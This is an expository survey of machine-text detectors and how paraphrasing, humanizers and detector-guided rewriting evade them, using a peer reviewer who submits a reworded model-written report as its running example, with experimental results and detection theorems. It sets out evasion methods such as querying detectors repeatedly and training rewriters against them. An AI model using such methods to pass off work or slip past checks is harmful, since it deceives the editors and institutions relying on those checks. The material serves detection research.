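# Evasion of machine-text and low-effort detectors by paraphrasing and adaptive rewriting

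## What the detectors measure and what rewriting changes

A machine-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Schools, journals and conferences run detectors on essays and reviews, usually to find out whether the author did the work, which is a slightly different question. Authors who want to get past the check can reword the text. Some do it by hand, some use a general-purpose model, and some pay for a humanizer, a rewriting tool meant to make machine text pass as human writing. Whether this works depends on the detector, the kind of rewording, and how much the author knows about the detector.

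A reviewer whom a journal pays to read a paper might instead give the abstract to a language model, ask for a referee report, have the report reworded and send it in. Such a reviewer is a shirker, someone who skips the work and wants the result to pass as honest effort. The editor is the overseer, who has to check the report and act on the check. The editor can ask who wrote the words, how much work the reviewer did, or how much the report tells a reader about the paper. These are separate questions, but they are easy to treat as one here because all three answers are bad.

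### Three questions about one report

Whether a model worded a peer review, how much work the reviewer did and how useful the review is are separate questions. A reviewer might read the paper for two days, draft four pages in clumsy English and ask a model to fix the grammar. The model then chooses many of the words, but the reviewer has done the work. Another reviewer might read only the abstract and type, by hand, that the paper is well written but could use more experiments. A machine-text detector would find no machine text in that report, even though the reviewer did almost no work. An expert who spots a fatal error in ten minutes has also done very little work, but has told the editor what matters most.

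Peer review rules often depend on these differences. The ICLR 2026 conference and the publisher Taylor & Francis let reviewers use a model to polish a review but not to supply its content. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can enforce this distinction. They started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier, then had models produce more reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input. At the lowest level, the "most disengaged reviewer" gave the model only the paper and the reviewing guidelines. At a higher level, a model expanded a reviewer's key points from an average of 163 words to 679. At the highest level, a model polished a complete human review without seeing the paper.

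Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught 98.3% and 95.8% of the reviews written entirely by a model. They made almost no mistakes on untouched human reviews, although those reviews have long been public and may have been in the detectors' training data. Of the polished human reviews, which the rules allow, Pangram labelled 3.1% and GPTZero 3.4% as plain "AI", a category meant for text without a human author. Translation by a model caused similar errors. The detectors therefore identify who wrote the words quite well, and their errors are concentrated in reviews where a person did the work but a model produced the final wording.

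Part of the trouble is defining AI-generated text. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, separate the facts of how a text was produced from the rule someone chooses for calling it AI-generated. One common rule sets a cut-off for the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that came from a model. A review with 40% machine tokens is machine text if the cut-off is 30% and human text if it is 50%. Other rules compare the passage with a body of human writing, regardless of how it was produced, so a stock phrase counts as human even when a model wrote it. Dycke and colleagues describe seven such rules, and the same text can be acceptable under one and forbidden under another.

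Identifying who had an idea is a separate problem from identifying who worded it. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) took 12,660 human reviews from 2021 or earlier and had models polish them, build full reviews around a few of their criticisms, or write new reviews from the papers alone. They then trained a classifier to label individual sentences by whether the point came from a person, a model or both. It scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The score fell to about 60% after the team restated the machine-worded sentences in a flat, uniform style, because the classifier had relied mostly on wording to judge where the ideas came from.

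Differences in content remained after the flattening. Of the models' points, 44.5% were generic to the field and another 38.6% were already explicit in the paper. A point already in the paper tells an editor little, whether a person or a model wrote it. Human reviewers brought in outside knowledge in 28.0% of their points, compared with 2.7% for the models.

The detectors in the rest of this section all measure style. Style gives evidence about who wrote the words, and any conclusion about effort is inferred from that. Watermarks and stored outputs also give evidence about authorship, but using them requires the model provider's help. Shared-information tests address the reader's question directly by scoring a report on how much it reveals about an independent report on the same task.

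### Scores based on predictability

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one, usually a likely one. The same model can also compute how probable each token in an existing text was. Likelihood detectors start from these probabilities. The literature calls them zero-shot because they need no training examples.

The basic quantity is perplexity. Take the logarithm of each token's probability, average over the text and change the sign:

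log PPL = −(1/L) · Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

Here L is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model had to choose from at each step. If a model gives four successive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. Replacing one of the 0.5 words with a synonym that the model rates at 0.02 raises the perplexity to about 6.3, assuming the other probabilities don't change. Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text, so a crude detector flags any text that scores below a set threshold.

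A detector that treats surprising text as human fails because some topics are more surprising than others. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. A model asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist will produce many words that rarely appear together. Without the prompt, the detector will score the text as surprising and therefore human. *DACTYL* (2025), a corpus of machine texts built to challenge detectors, also notes that a suitable prompt can push perplexity arbitrarily high. A detector therefore needs an estimate of how surprising each particular text should be.

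Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, got that idea from the text's close neighbours. Their method blanks out about 15% of the words, lets another model fill the gaps, and repeats this around a hundred times. It then compares the log-probability of the original with the average over the altered versions:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(altered x)

A model picks wordings that it rates as probable, so its text sits near a local peak in probability, and almost any change makes the text less probable. Human text generally doesn't sit near such a peak, so changes raise its probability about as often as they lower it, and d is near zero. Because d approximates the curvature of the probability function around the text, it is called probability curvature. On news articles from a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best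 earlier method (AUROC, explained below, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection). DetectGPT works best when it can use the model that wrote the text, but an editor seldom knows which model that was.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the rewritten versions of the text that DetectGPT uses. Instead, it compares each token with the tokens the model might have drawn given the same preceding words. It subtracts the expected log-probability from the actual one and divides by the standard deviation. Machine texts score around 3 and human texts around 0. Because it needs only one pass through the model, it runs about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

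Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. It uses two closely related models. One supplies the log-perplexity of the text. For the denominator, the method computes how surprising one model's predictions are, on average, to the other (the cross-perplexity). The score is the ratio:

B = log PPL / log cross-PPL

When a passage is hard for anybody to predict, both numbers rise and the ratio barely changes. Human texts average about 1, and the detector labels text as machine-written if it scores below the published threshold of 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73 despite its high perplexity.

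Such a score measures how readily a similar language model could have produced the text, which is closely related to who wrote it but not the same. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because it appears so often in models' training data that they have nearly memorized it. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and three scored as machine-written.

### Trained classifiers

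The other family of detectors learns from labelled examples. A developer collects texts known to come from humans or models and trains a program to distinguish them. In the simplest version, people choose the features. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) computed 22 features, including the variance of sentence length, the rate of contractions and the density of hedging words. In the stronger version, the developer takes a pretrained language network, adds a layer that outputs the probability that a text is machine-written, and trains the whole network on the examples. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products of this type.

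A classifier trained on human and machine texts learns whatever separates them, including differences that have nothing to do with authorship. Model answers run longer than human ones, for example, so Baidya and colleagues had to match the two by length before training, or the classifier could have scored well on length alone. After this matching, the adjusted networks reached an AUROC of 0.994 or more on new texts from the same collection, but all of them did worse on texts from a different one. Mitchell and colleagues had found that classifiers that matched DetectGPT on English news failed altogether on German.

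### Why rewording moves the scores

Paraphrasing works against the likelihood methods because it changes the quantities they measure. It replaces some of the model's high-probability words with less probable ones. This raises perplexity, as in the four-word example, and with it the numerator of the Binoculars score. DetectGPT is especially exposed because it relies on the finding that small rewrites of machine text are less probable than the original. A paraphrase is already such a rewrite, so the submitted text is no longer at a local peak in probability when DetectGPT tests it.

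The effect of rewording on trained classifiers is harder to predict, because nobody has a full list of the cues they use. Rewording removes some cues, leaves others and may add new ones. It also makes the text less like the classifier's training examples, and classifiers do badly on unfamiliar text whether or not it has been reworded.

Bao and colleagues had a small paraphrasing model reword ChatGPT's texts one sentence at a time. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.96 to 0.87, that of a trained classifier from 0.75 to 0.65, and that of DetectGPT from 0.83 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. They suspected that the scores fell because sentences reworded in isolation no longer fitted together. When they instead swapped two neighbouring words in each long sentence, detection dropped by a similar amount. Damaging a text can evidently lower its score about as much as improving it can, so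 evasion results are hard to interpret without a measure of text quality.

Detection also depends on who rewords a text and what text they reword. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, compared four versions of the same 1,800 items: the human text, a model's unedited text, the human text reworded by a model, and the model's text reworded by the same model. They set every detector to flag 1% of the human texts.

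| Version of the text | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from a model | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Model text, reworded by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Human text, reworded by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% |

When a model rewords its own text, the new version reflects the same preferences, so most of the signal stays. When it rewords a human text, the result is constrained by the person's content and order, which probably keeps it less predictable, though Perrone and Romano find that the amount of rewording also matters. The bottom row is mildly good news for the reviewer who used a model only for polishing, but it also means that a low score doesn't prove a person chose the words.

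Rewriting may also make text harder for one detector to identify but easier for another. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had models rewrite US government prose in a stereotyped machine style, then ran the drafts through an open humanizer. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT distinguished the humanized versions from the human originals better than they had distinguished the drafts, with AUROC rising from about 0.55 to between 0.65 and 0.69. For Jev, a general decision model that is asked who produced the text, AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.864. On the newest passages, from 2026, the two likelihood methods tended to rank the machine drafts as more human than the originals, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. There were only 38 such passages, and Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this result.

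### Thresholds and error rates

Each of these detectors returns a score, and to act on it an overseer needs a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. (Binoculars gives machine text low scores, so its threshold works in reverse.) The false-positive rate is the share of human or honest texts above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of machine texts above it. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside its false-positive rate. A common measure is the detection rate at 1% false positives.

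AUROC is meant to evaluate a detector without a fixed threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a detector scores 100 human and 100 machine texts. Of the human texts, 95 score below 0.3, but five stiffly formal ones score 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. Ten of the machine texts score 0.99 and the other 90 score 0.6. The ten beat all 100 human texts and the 90 beat 95 of them, so AUROC is (10 × 100 + 90 × 95) / 10,000 = 0.955. That looks excellent. Here is what the editor gets:

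| Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 0.945 | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector misses nine in ten machine-generated texts. It can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only one hundredth of that range. A detector that caught no machine texts at false-positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

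A real detector can also have an AUROC well above chance and still catch few machine texts at a low false-positive rate. In tests by Wang and colleagues, RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing program, had an AUROC of 0.717 on the machine drafts but caught only 4.3% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than random flagging would. Jev had an AUROC of 0.864 on humanized texts and caught 57% of them at the same false-positive rate. Hans and colleagues therefore argue that AUROC alone is inadequate, and report that Binoculars catches over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

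Such small false-positive rates matter because detectors are used to check large numbers of mostly honest people. The NeurIPS 2025 conference collected more than 75,000 reviews. Saha and colleagues point out that if all were honest, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250. The share of reports that are machine-written also matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them with a 3% false-positive rate. It would flag 45 machine-written reports and about 28 honest ones, so more than a third of the accused reviewers would have done nothing wrong.

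A detector's false positive rate depends on which texts count as honest. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of machine influence on peer review, set the threshold of a detector called MELD so that only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023 would exceed it. At that threshold, MELD flagged nearly every review that a model wrote, but also 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished. Those flags are correct if language models are banned entirely, but if polishing is allowed, they are false positives, and the rate for polished reviews is 39.5% rather than 0.1%. An editor who relies on a published rate without checking which texts it counts as honest may therefore be off by a factor of several hundred.

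### What the rewriter knows

Results on evasion vary a great deal with what the rewriter can find out about the detector. Four levels of knowledge cover the cases.

The rewriter may know nothing about the detector. Our reviewer might have the report reworded because it sounded wooden, or from a vague feeling that rewording is safer. The sentence-by-sentence paraphrases of Bao and colleagues are also done without knowledge of the detector. So is the repeated rewording that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, in which a paraphrasing model rewords its own output several times without using the detector's score.

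A rewriter who anticipates the detector expects the text to be checked and has some idea of what the check looks for. The reviewer has heard that detectors flag smooth, even prose, so they roughen the report. That guess may be wrong, and the experiment with the open humanizer showed that a change that helps against one kind of score can hurt against another.

A reviewer with query access can submit drafts to the detector and see the results before the editor does. If the detector catches 90% of reworded drafts and the results are independent, a reviewer who tries twenty drafts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The true figure will be lower because drafts of one report resemble each other, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that one passes.

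Finally, the rewriter may be able to train against the detector, using its scores to adjust a rewriting model until the output reliably passes. This training takes expertise and computing power, but it only has to be done once, and anyone can then use the resulting model. A reviewer who buys such a tool may evade the detector without knowing anything about detectors, because the tool's developers supplied that knowledge.

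Some methods fall between the levels. Sadasivan and colleagues contrast their approach with one that uses a stand-in detector to guide word and sentence substitutions. Such a rewriter can query the stand-in but can only anticipate the detector that will judge the text, so its success depends on how similar the two detectors are.

Adaptive rewriting commonly means any rewriting guided by some knowledge of the detector. Most published detection rates were measured on machine text that nobody had reworded, so they don't cover even rewriting done without that knowledge. The 90% rate for Binoculars is one example, and Hans and colleagues explicitly make no guarantees against a motivated adversary.

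## What theorems say about the limits of detection

Experiments can only test detectors and rewriters that somebody has built, but a theorem can cover every possible detector, including ones with unlimited computing power, as long as its assumptions about human and machine writing hold. The best-known theorem on machine-text detection, from Sadasivan and colleagues, sets an upper limit on AUROC, and the best-known reply shows how that limit rises when the detector has more text. The basic mathematics is short, and most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions describe real writing.

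### The ceiling for a single text

Human reviewers and a model differ in how likely they are to write a referee report with a given property. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest such difference in probability over all possible properties. If 60% of machine reports and 40% of human reports contain a numbered list, TV is at least 0.2. It is exactly 0.2 if no other property, however complicated, separates the two sources better.

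Being flagged by a detector is also a property of a text. Machine texts have it with a probability equal to the detection rate, and human texts with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. These two probabilities can't differ by more than TV, so for every detector and every threshold:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The highest curve this inequality allows starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees and flattens out at 1. It covers the whole unit square except for a triangle in the top left corner, whose two short sides both have length 1 − TV. Therefore:

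AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.68, and at a 1% false-positive rate it catches at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts come from a model, even the best possible detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time, which is 40% when TV is 0.2.

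The best detector may fall well below this ceiling. In the example with the numbered lists, an editor who wants only 1% false positives has to flag a random one in forty of the reports with lists. That catches 1.5% of the machine reports, and the AUROC is 0.60. Catching 21% is possible only if the difference is concentrated, for instance if a fifth of machine reports contain something that no human would write. An editor can't tell from TV alone which of these situations applies.

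### The reply from many samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but object that a detector can often use more than one text. Their example is a Twitter account that might be a bot. Each post provides little evidence, but small differences add up over the hundreds of posts an account may have.

Suppose an editor has n texts, all from the same source and each drawn independently. Take the property that separates the two sources best. Human texts have it with probability p and machine texts with probability p + TV. The editor counts the texts that have the property and decides that the source is a machine if the count is above the midpoint, n(p + TV/2). To cause a mistake, the count has to stray from its average by at least n·TV/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about independent draws, limits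 the chance of this to exp(−n·TV²/2). The false-positive rate is therefore at most exp(−n·TV²/2), and the detection rate is at least 1 minus the same amount. The distance between the two kinds of collection must be at least as large as the gap between these rates:

TV for n texts ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2)

With TV = 0.2 and n = 200, the exponent is −4 and the distance is at least 0.96. In the list example, the editor would expect about 80 lists if humans wrote the reports and 120 if a model did, and would set the cut-off at 100. Both error rates would be below 2%, even though the same property is nearly useless for judging one report.

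| Number of independent texts | Distance guaranteed if TV = 0.2 | Distance guaranteed if TV = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | none |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 800 | over 0.99 | 0.96 |

If TV halves, the editor needs four times as many texts. Chakraborty and colleagues also write as though the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, which the list example contradicts. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best detector's AUROC is never below (1 + TV)/2, and this lower bound also approaches 1 as the collection grows.

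The experimental results broadly agree with the theory. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two independent passages instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered a trained detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts.

### One essay, or a mixed source

An editor with a single 200-sentence referee report doesn't have 200 independent samples, because the sentences share a topic, an author and perhaps a prompt. If every sentence repeated the first, all 200 would give no more evidence than one. Sadasivan and colleagues make this objection, and add that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write the same assignment many times.

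Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences. Sentences are grouped, for example by topic, and a number ρ from 0 to 1 measures how strongly each sentence depends on the earlier ones in its group. The stronger the dependence, the more sentences the detector needs. The proof works only if the dependence, added up over the whole text, stays below n·TV/2. With TV = 0.2 and groups of 20 sentences, ρ has to be below about 0.105. Above that, the theorem gives no guarantee for an essay with the same structure, however long, although detection might still work.

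Mixing sources also weakens the argument. If the owner of a Twitter account writes half the posts and a model writes the rest, in random order, TV per post falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the guaranteed distance for 200 posts falls from 0.96 to 0.26. Something similar can happen within a text written entirely by a model. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) treats some stretches of machine text as if they came from the human distribution, and proves that reliable detection is easier when there are fewer such stretches.

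*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026; a different Chakraborty) gives the most complete answer so far. In its model, each token can depend on a fixed number of earlier tokens, so tokens need not be independent. Human text can come from any of a class of writers with different habits. An editor replaces each token of the machine text with probability ε and can choose any replacement, taking into account the text so far.

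Li and colleagues find an exact boundary between possible and impossible detection. For each human writer, they consider the largest factor by which the model's probability for a word in context exceeds the writer's. R is the smallest such factor across human writers, and ε is the share of tokens the editor can replace. If ε is at least 1 − 1/R, the editor can make the machine text exactly match the distribution of the writer with the smallest factor, and no amount of text will help the detector. If ε is smaller, there are tests whose false-positive and false-negative rates both go to zero as the text gets longer. To prevent detection, the editor must replace a fifth of the tokens when R = 1.25 and 90% when R = 10.

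More text therefore helps a detector overcome light editing, but not editing past the boundary. Because R depends on the single most revealing word and context, the boundary can look very favourable to detectors even when that word hardly ever appears. A detector might then need far more text than any one report contains. The test that Li and colleagues construct also requires knowing ε and the full class of human writers, knowledge they say is generally unavailable in practice.

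The proof suggested changing existing detectors to limit how strongly any one token can count against machine authorship. Li and colleagues tested this on machine text after replacing 20% of it with human passages at random places. With the limit, Binoculars' detection rate rose by 27 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate.

### Which human writers?

The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues holds for any distribution of human text, including one person's writing, but the total variation distance (TV) depends heavily on which distribution is chosen. Schnell argues that no standard distribution of human prose exists, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam write differently. He compares two studies of non-native English writers. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English proficiency test and found an average false-positive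 rate of 61.3%. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and reported near-perfect separation and no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. The studies used different detectors and different essays, so their results don't conflict.

A teacher usually doesn't know which distribution a student writes from. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the basic inequality to each student separately. Suppose the false-positive rate must be at most 1% for every student, and the student who writes most like the model is at a distance of 0.05 from it. The detector can then catch at most 1% + 5% = 6% of machine texts.

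If the university limits only the average false-positive rate, the false flags fall on students who write like the model. Suppose a tenth of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the model. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest work, which is 7.5% of all honest submissions. Garland chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument doesn't require models to improve, only a group of students diverse enough that some write like the model.

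The inequality can also be used to put a lower bound on TV from a detector's accuracy. Garland points out that if a classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of human and machine texts, TV is at least 2a − 1. Pangram's results in the peer-review test by Saha and colleagues therefore put the TV between fully machine-written and untouched human reviews close to 0.98 or higher, so the theorem barely limits detection in that case. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might succeed.

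### Whether better models close the gap

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that total variation distance (TV) falls as language models become more advanced. They tested this on an artificial language small enough to compute TV exactly, and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text, so for GPT-2 they sorted the vocabulary into five classes and compared short sequences of classes. TV fell as the models grew in both experiments. But using only five classes hides most of the differences between texts, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about the full TV, and even weaker evidence about current chatbots.

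*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the stronger claim that detection is a "transient phenomenon". The argument relies on Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where TV is the total variation distance. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts human text than the true human distribution would. Training a model to predict human text lowers KL, so TV should also vanish in the long run.

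KL adds up over tokens. Suppose each token adds only 0.001 to the KL, measured in natural logarithms. Over a report of 1,000 tokens, KL is 1, and Pinsker's inequality allows a TV of up to 0.71. At 2,000 tokens the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible TV, so it no longer rules out anything. A model could therefore be extremely good at predicting the next word and still be easy to detect over a whole report.

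Developers also train base models, which have only learned to continue text, to follow instructions and give helpful answers. This training rewards answers that people like, which may differ from what people would write. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B continue the first sentences of human texts. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average human probability of 96.7%, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. The instruction-tuned model's continuations received 30.3% and 17.1%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that the further training moves text away from the style of a large human corpus and makes detectors flag it more often.

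Base models are not close to TV = 0. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from base models and seven other variants. It was 97.33% accurate on new base-model texts, though it did better on every other variant. The commercial detectors may have been trained on little base-model text. Training for helpfulness does seem to keep machine style distinct, but some of the apparent gap comes from how the detectors were trained.

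Developers can aim directly for a small total variation (TV) distance between machine and human text. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), ordinary models given only a topic wrote social media posts that an idealized detector, trained on the same kind of text, could identify perfectly. When the models were further trained on human posts, the detector's accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points. TV distance therefore depends on more than how advanced a model is. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that developers control the distribution of machine text and could also deliberately keep it distinct from human writing. Watermarking does this, though separate impossibility results address whether a watermark can survive rewriting.

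The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is arguably almost 1 already, because models choose words with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. A limited set of seeds can produce only a limited set of texts, and a human is very unlikely to write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a detector without the seed couldn't find this pattern in a reasonable time. They prove that if the pseudorandom generator is good enough, the original ceiling on detection still holds for all practical detectors, apart from a negligible correction.

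### What rewording does to the distance

Rewording changes the distribution of machine text, so the limit on detector performance depends on the total variation distance between reworded machine text and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues state this for paraphrases of a given passage. If the rewriter expresses the passage's meaning much as people would, the distance is small and every possible detector performs badly. But the theorem doesn't show that any actual rewriter achieves this. Rewriting programs produce their own patterns, and a humanizer may leave traces that neither people nor ordinary chatbots leave.

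A large drop in one detector's score is weak evidence that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text has dropped. In the experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.252. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means DetectGPT usually ranked paraphrased texts as more human than human-written ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.748. By the formula that sets the maximum AUROC for a given TV, TV must still have been at least 0.29, so the paraphrased texts remained partly distinguishable from human writing.

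Reversing the scores wouldn't help an editor much, because machine text that nobody had reworded would then pass. An editor has to choose one rule without knowing whether the author used a rewriter, or which one, and the limit on that rule may be tighter than the limit for any single rewriter. Detection also gets harder if honest authors use the same rewriter, because by the data-processing inequality, putting their text and machine text through one program can't increase the distance between them.

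### From wording to work

These theorems concern the best possible detector, which knows the distributions of human and machine text exactly. A real detector may come close to that or do no better than guessing, even if the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost 1. An editor can find out how well Binoculars or Pangram performs today only by testing it on the kind of text it will be used on.

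The theorems also concern the source of a text, not the work that went into it. Schnell notes that there are several steps between finding that a text resembles machine writing and charging someone with breaking the rules, and that each step needs its own evidence.

The same mathematics applies to effort if "honest reports" and "skipped reports" replace human and machine text. Suppose human and machine wording never overlap, so a perfect machine-text detector exists. A model wrote all of the skipped reports, but 30% of the honest reviewers also had a model polish their reports, and the polished wording looks just like that of the skipped reports. TV between honest and skipped reports is then 0.7, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 71% on the detection rate at 1% false positives. But an editor judging by wording alone can detect at most 3.3% of skipped reports at that rate, because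 every machine-worded report looks equally suspicious and the editor can flag only a few of them, chosen at random, without exceeding 1% false positives.

The detector in the example already recognizes machine wording perfectly, so a better one can't improve on this. The editor needs other evidence, for example from the content of the report or from the reviewer. Schnell notes that someone who can ask questions can choose those that the two kinds of author are likely to answer most differently, and can base each question on the previous answer. An editor could ask why the reviewer doubts a particular result, or what would change if the sample were twice as large. The answers show whether the reviewer understands the paper now, but this is only indirect evidence of how much work went into the report.

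## Experiments in which the rewriter does not consult the detector

In the simplest experiment on evasion, researchers collect machine texts, have a program reword each one once, and run the same detector before and after. The program never receives the detector's score, just as a reviewer might put a finished report through a paraphraser without checking it against a detector. In 2023, most style detectors did badly in such experiments. Results since then are more mixed, and in some experiments rewording made machine text easier to detect.

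### DIPPER

Most paraphrasers before 2023 worked on one sentence at a time. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built one that rewords whole paragraphs, using novels with more than one English translation. They paired the translations of each passage, shuffled the sentences of one, and trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to turn it into the other. The resulting model, DIPPER, can merge and split sentences, move content around, and swap "he" for "Churchill" where the context allows. Users can choose how much it changes the text.

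Three language models continued passages from Wikipedia, and DIPPER reworded each continuation once. Krishna and colleagues cut all versions to the same length and set every detector to flag 1% of the human continuations. The table shows how much of two models' text the detectors caught before and after the heaviest rewording.

| Detector | GPT-2 XL, before | GPT-2 XL, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
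|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 26.5%* | 4.5%* |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 15.6% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 28.5% | 1.2% | 7.3% |

*At 20% false positives, because DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's texts at 1%.

The fall from 70.3% to 4.6% is large, but it is the only case in the table where the detector worked reasonably well before the texts were reworded. GPTZero, then a new product, caught fewer than one in seven of the unaltered texts. DetectGPT caught 26.5% of those from GPT-3.5, barely more than flagging a fifth of them at random would catch. OpenAI's classifier did better on long answers to questions, where it caught 59.2% of GPT-2 XL's texts before rewording and 32.7% after. Its detection rate on GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed, going from 40.5% to 38.1%. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because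 of its low accuracy.

RankGen, a model that judges how well a passage continues a text, was not designed as a detector. It flagged more texts after they were paraphrased. Krishna and colleagues attributed this to the paraphrases being poorer continuations than the originals.

A paraphrase is of little use if it changes the meaning. Human paraphrases averaged 0.76 on an automatic similarity measure, and 94.3% of the heaviest rewordings of GPT-2 XL's Wikipedia texts scored above that, as did 88.4% for GPT-3.5. Three English teachers and editors also compared 60 originals with their paraphrases. Of their ratings, 81% were in the top two of five grades, but only 46% were in the top grade, and the second allows errors in minor details. The share in the top two grades fell from 95% for the lightest rewording to 70% for the heaviest.

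None of the 60 paraphrases had reordered content. DetectGPT caught only 4.6% of paraphrases with reordering and 8.7% of those without it. DIPPER sometimes left content out and tended to change unfamiliar names. In a referee report, a changed name could turn the method under review into a different one. To find such errors, a reviewer who wanted to avoid the work of reading the paper would have to check the report against it.

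### More than one round

Sadasivan and colleagues got large drops in detection with a much smaller paraphraser, which has 222 million parameters and rewords each sentence separately. On 1,000 news-style passages from GPT-2 Medium, again with 1% false positives, paraphrasing cut the share caught by one version of DetectGPT from 59.9% to 8.4%, and by the smaller of two trained OpenAI detectors from 88.1% to 10.5%. The larger OpenAI detector's rate fell only from 100% to 92.5% on these passages, but it fell further on news-style text from another model (95.6% to 47.9%) and on medical text (90.2% to 60.6%).

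One detector's detection rate on the news-style passages rose from 2.6% to 41.1%. That detector scores texts by entropy, which is roughly how uncertain a language model's prediction of each next word is.

A single round of paraphrasing lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598, so the drop to 0.252 that Sadasivan and colleagues also report must have taken more than one round. For repeated paraphrasing, they replaced the small paraphraser with DIPPER or a chat model and fed its output back into it up to five times. The trained detectors got worse with every round but held up better than the likelihood methods. This result may overstate their robustness. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned from the same human news articles used for comparison, which would make those articles unusually easy to recognize as human.

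Repeated paraphrasing also loses more of the meaning. Crowdworkers rated 20 passages after each round of DIPPER. In 70% of ratings after the first round, they judged that the paraphrase kept all or most of the information. After the fifth round, that share was 61%, and in 17.5% of ratings they judged that the paraphrase shared little more than a topic with the original. The chat model did better, with 92% after one round and 80% after five, but its share of ratings in the top grade fell from 45% to 18%. A question-answering program's accuracy fell much less, from 97% on the original passages to 95.5% after five rounds of DIPPER, probably because most questions concerned a single fact.

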